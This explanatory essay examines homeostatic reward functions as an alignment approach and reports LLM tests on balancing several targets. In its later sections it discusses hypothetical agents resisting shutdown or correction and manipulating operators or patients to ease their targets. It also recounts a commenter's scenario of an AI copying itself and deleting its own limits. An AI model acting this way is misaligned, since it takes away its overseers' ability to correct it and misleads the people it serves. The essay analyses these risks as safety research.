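The agent's choice depends on the squaring as well as the targets. If the person has nothing yet and the agent has only four units to give, giving four units of food leaves a squared loss of 1 + 25 = 26, while giving two units of each good leaves 9 + 9 = 18. If the agent added up the plain distances instead, both choices would leave a loss of 6, and it would have no reason to split the units between the two goods.

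### Reward for getting closer to the set point

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward, so a designer who wants to use it has to turn set points into rewards. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did this in a theory of animal behaviour. They call the distance between an animal's internal state and its set point the drive, D, and define reward as the reduction in drive:

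r = D(before) − D(after)

If the reward is the drop in squared distance from a target of 5, moving from 3 to 5 earns 4 − 0 = 4, and moving on to 7 earns 0 − 4 = −4. A single large meal that took the animal straight from 3 to 7 would earn 4 − 4 = 0.

Their general formula for the drive is

D = (Σ |targetᵢ − levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

When n is larger than m and m is larger than 1, one unmet need makes it less rewarding to meet another. With n = 4 and m = 2, making up a food shortage of 2 units gives a reward of 4 if the animal lacks nothing else, but only 0.85 if it is also 3 units short of water. With squared distance (n = 2, m = 1), the reward would be 4 in both cases.

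These rewards can cancel out along a path. An agent that goes from 3 to 5 and stays there earns 4 and then 0. One that goes from 3 to 15 and then to 5 earns −96 and then +100. Both total 4, although the second agent passed through a state that might have killed an animal. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, solves this. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, rearranging the sum gives

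total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive D₀, so maximising reward also minimises the discounted deviations, as long as γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, the detour through 15 gives a total discounted reward of −6, compared with 4 for the direct route. With γ = 0.999, which suits an agent that plans far ahead, the detour gives 3.9, so any other benefit worth more than 0.1 would make it worthwhile.

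The method also works with modern neural networks. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to look for red and blue food, which supplied two different nutrients. Its reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and poor posture. The robot's long-run diet depended on how its simulated body used the nutrients and how heavily its reward weighted each one.

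Weights matter most when the agent can't meet every target. Suppose the only available meal provides two units of food for each unit of drink, and both targets are still 5. With equal weights, the best choice is three portions, which give 6 units of food and 3 of drink. If drink has four times the weight of food, the best choice is 3.75 portions, which give 7.5 and 3.75. By setting the weights, the designer therefore decides who or what gets too little, perhaps without realising it.

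### The case for safety

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has argued since 2017 that such goals would make AI safer. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, score an agent by

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight on each objective. Their first argument is that the stakes are bounded. An agent that maximises paperclips always gains by making another, but one with a target of 100 can stop at about 100 and rest if its other targets are met. Going over the target also counts as a failure, which is stricter than asking an agent not to try too hard.

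The second argument is that having several targets discourages extremes. As one quantity nears its target, further effort on it brings less benefit, so the agent turns to whichever objective is further behind. Safety can be one of these objectives, for example if the agent aims to disturb its surroundings as little as possible. The safety objective also needs a limit, or the agent might use all its resources checking that it is safe. Money and other resources have no natural target, so the paper recommends valuing them with diminishing returns. If the value of each resource is the square root of its amount, 10 units of one and none of another are worth about 3.2 in total, while 5 of each are worth about 4.5.

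Their third argument is that an agent that has met its targets has much less to gain by continuing to run than a paperclip maximiser does. The maximiser has a reason to resist being shut down, because shutdown would stop it from making more paperclips.

The formula only partly supports these arguments, because the agent's score can't rise above zero but the penalty for a deviation can grow without limit. Whether the agent has a reason to resist shutdown therefore depends on what would happen to its quantities afterwards. An agent that has finished making paperclips has little reason to resist, because the paperclips would stay in their box. But if an agent heats a house in winter, and the temperature would fall 15 degrees without it, shutdown would bring a penalty of 225 at every step for as long as the house stayed cold. An attacker could also control such an agent by threatening to push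 one of its quantities far out of range.

### Making sure of the target

Even an agent that has reached its target may take extreme steps to stay there. If the outcome is uncertain, the expected squared loss is

(average − target)² + variance

so the agent benefits from reducing the variance even when the average is exactly right. Suppose it has made its 100 paperclips, and there is a 1% chance that a thief will take them all. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100², or 100, the same as the loss from being certain to end up 10 paperclips short. The agent would therefore give up nine paperclips to hire a guard who removed the risk.

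Keramati and Gutkin found the same caution in a simulated agent, which learned to prefer a steady supply of food to a risky one with the same average. This caution would discourage an AI agent from gambling, but also encourage it to devote a lot of resources to security.

A commenter under the 2025 post extended this argument to an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, so that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't bother to build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%, with almost no effort from the original. The commenter argued that giving the AI other objectives wouldn't help, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

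Pihlakas and Three Laws accepted that this could happen and said that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. They disagreed that making the copy would have almost no downside for the original agent, because it would be accountable for whatever the copy did. They also said that a properly built copy would have several objectives, see diminishing returns from building walls, and take account of the original's other targets. Finally, they said that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away, so the agent does not need to keep them in the bin forever.

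The last reply is the strongest, because an agent whose task ends on delivery has no reason to build the fortress. It doesn't help with continuing tasks, such as heating a house. The replies about the copy mostly describe how it should be built, whereas the objection was about what the original would choose to build. Damage done by the copy would deter the original only if it changed one of the quantities in the original's own formula. Another commenter thought the approach was a great way to design agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that can't copy themselves in large numbers, and that seems to be where it is most useful.

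A designer could also cap the loss. With a cap of 25, the risk of theft would add only 0.25 to the expected loss, and the guard would no longer be worth nine paperclips. But an agent already more than 5 paperclips off target would have no reason to prevent the count from drifting further from it.

### Can language models keep a balance?

All these arguments assume that the agent actually pursues its set points. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, had built eight small grid worlds to test agents on homeostasis, diminishing returns and sharing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on text versions of four tasks:

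- Sustainability: harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more of them remain.
- One target: keep a single level near 100 while random changes push it up and down.
- Two targets: do the same with two independent levels.
- Diminishing returns: divide up to ten units per step between two resources, each worth less the more of it the model has already collected.

Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step it received the current amounts and the rewards for its last action. In the tasks with targets it could only add to a level, so only random changes could lower a level that was too high. The simple rule of adding the shortfall when a level was below 100, and nothing otherwise, would have worked well.

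Both models mostly succeeded with one target. On sustainability, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too greedily, while GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little, in one run repeating a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes. With two targets, both models often managed for a while and then pushed one level far too high. These are some of the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose as illustrations:

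| Model and task | Start of the main runaway phase | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 31 | 3 and 10,978 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 42 | 5 and 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Step 67 | 3 and 131 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, diminishing returns | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, diminishing returns, with a hint | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

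Problems sometimes began earlier than these dates. In the first run, the second level was already 301 above its target at step 30. The hint in the last row was a sentence telling the model that balancing the two totals is beneficial. It improved performance considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. In the online summary *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures, which start at different steps and affect different objectives. This is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the runs that failed. The labels on the published examples allow a rough estimate. One of GPT-4o mini's two-target runs comes from the ninth sheet of a file that contains only runs with failures, so probably at least nine of its ten runs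 went wrong in some way. The same reasoning gives at least six of ten for Claude 3.5 Haiku on diminishing returns without the hint. Some of these failures may have been mild, such as needless oscillation.

The researchers compare the models to runaway optimisers and suggest that, under uncertainty, the models may fall back on maximising a single objective. They also suggest that a model may copy its own recent actions, or that long repetition may shift its activations, as some conversations do in persona drift. Copying fits the worst run well. While keeping the first level close to its target, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second level, then 20, then 25, and continued in steps of 5, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325. A model continuing a number pattern would add growing amounts like these even if it had no tendency to maximise anything.

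Hiding the earlier steps could separate these explanations. The current levels were enough to choose a good action, so a model that was only copying its own earlier actions should improve without the history. The prompt may also have contributed, since it told the models to "optimise for the best rewards". Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results don't show how often current models would fail. Several runs looked healthy for dozens of steps, so a short test can miss the problem.

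### Who sets the targets, and when should they move?

An agent's actual target may differ from the one its designer specified. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for tasty food. Suppose the target is 5, each unit eaten carries a bonus of 4, and the rest of the reward is the reduction in squared distance from the target. The sixth unit then gives a total reward of 3, the seventh 1 and the eighth −1, so an agent that considers one unit at a time stops at 7. Similarly, a developer who added a bonus for user approval to a homeostatic reward could unintentionally shift the agent's actual target.

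An agent can also aim at a misleading measurement. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories, because they estimate a food's benefit from its taste. An AI agent with a target for a patient's reported pain might meet it by persuading the patient to report less pain.

Some targets should change. Allostasis is regulation that prepares for a predicted demand, and in many accounts it does this by moving the set point in advance. For example, a heating system might raise its target temperature before a cold night.

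An agent can learn to prepare for a disturbance without changing its set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the animals learned to warm themselves when the signal came, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response with a fixed set point, because warming up early reduced its later deviations from that point.

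When the need itself changes, as when a doctor prescribes a different dose, prediction isn't enough and someone has to change the target. An agent that could change its own target could reduce its loss to zero by setting the target to the current level. If only people can change it, the agent may have a reason to stop them, because following the new target would increase its loss under the present one. With a squared loss and a present target of 5, keeping the quantity at 6 gives a loss of 1 at every step, while keeping it at 15 gives a loss of 100. The claim that homeostatic agents accept correction more easily is therefore more convincing for small corrections than for large ones, which may be the most urgent. A designer could make the goal "stay near whatever value the operator sets", but the agent might then try to influence the operator to choose a value that is easy to maintain.

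### Steady levels, changing actions

A homeostatic agent keeps a quantity within a range by changing what it does, as a body sweats or shivers to keep its temperature steady. The simulated robot has to head for red food when it is short of one nutrient and blue food when it is short of the other.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the last run in the table, GPT-4o mini gave all ten units to the second resource at every step from 6 to 100. Those 95 identical actions would get a perfect score for consistency, even though they ruined the balance.

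Success at such a task also wouldn't show that an agent is invariant to rewording or flattery. A model might hold both levels near 100 for a whole run and then fail when someone calls the potatoes "units" or remarks that more is always better. To check this, a tester would have to repeat the run with those changes and compare how far the levels move from 100, allowing for the noise floor.
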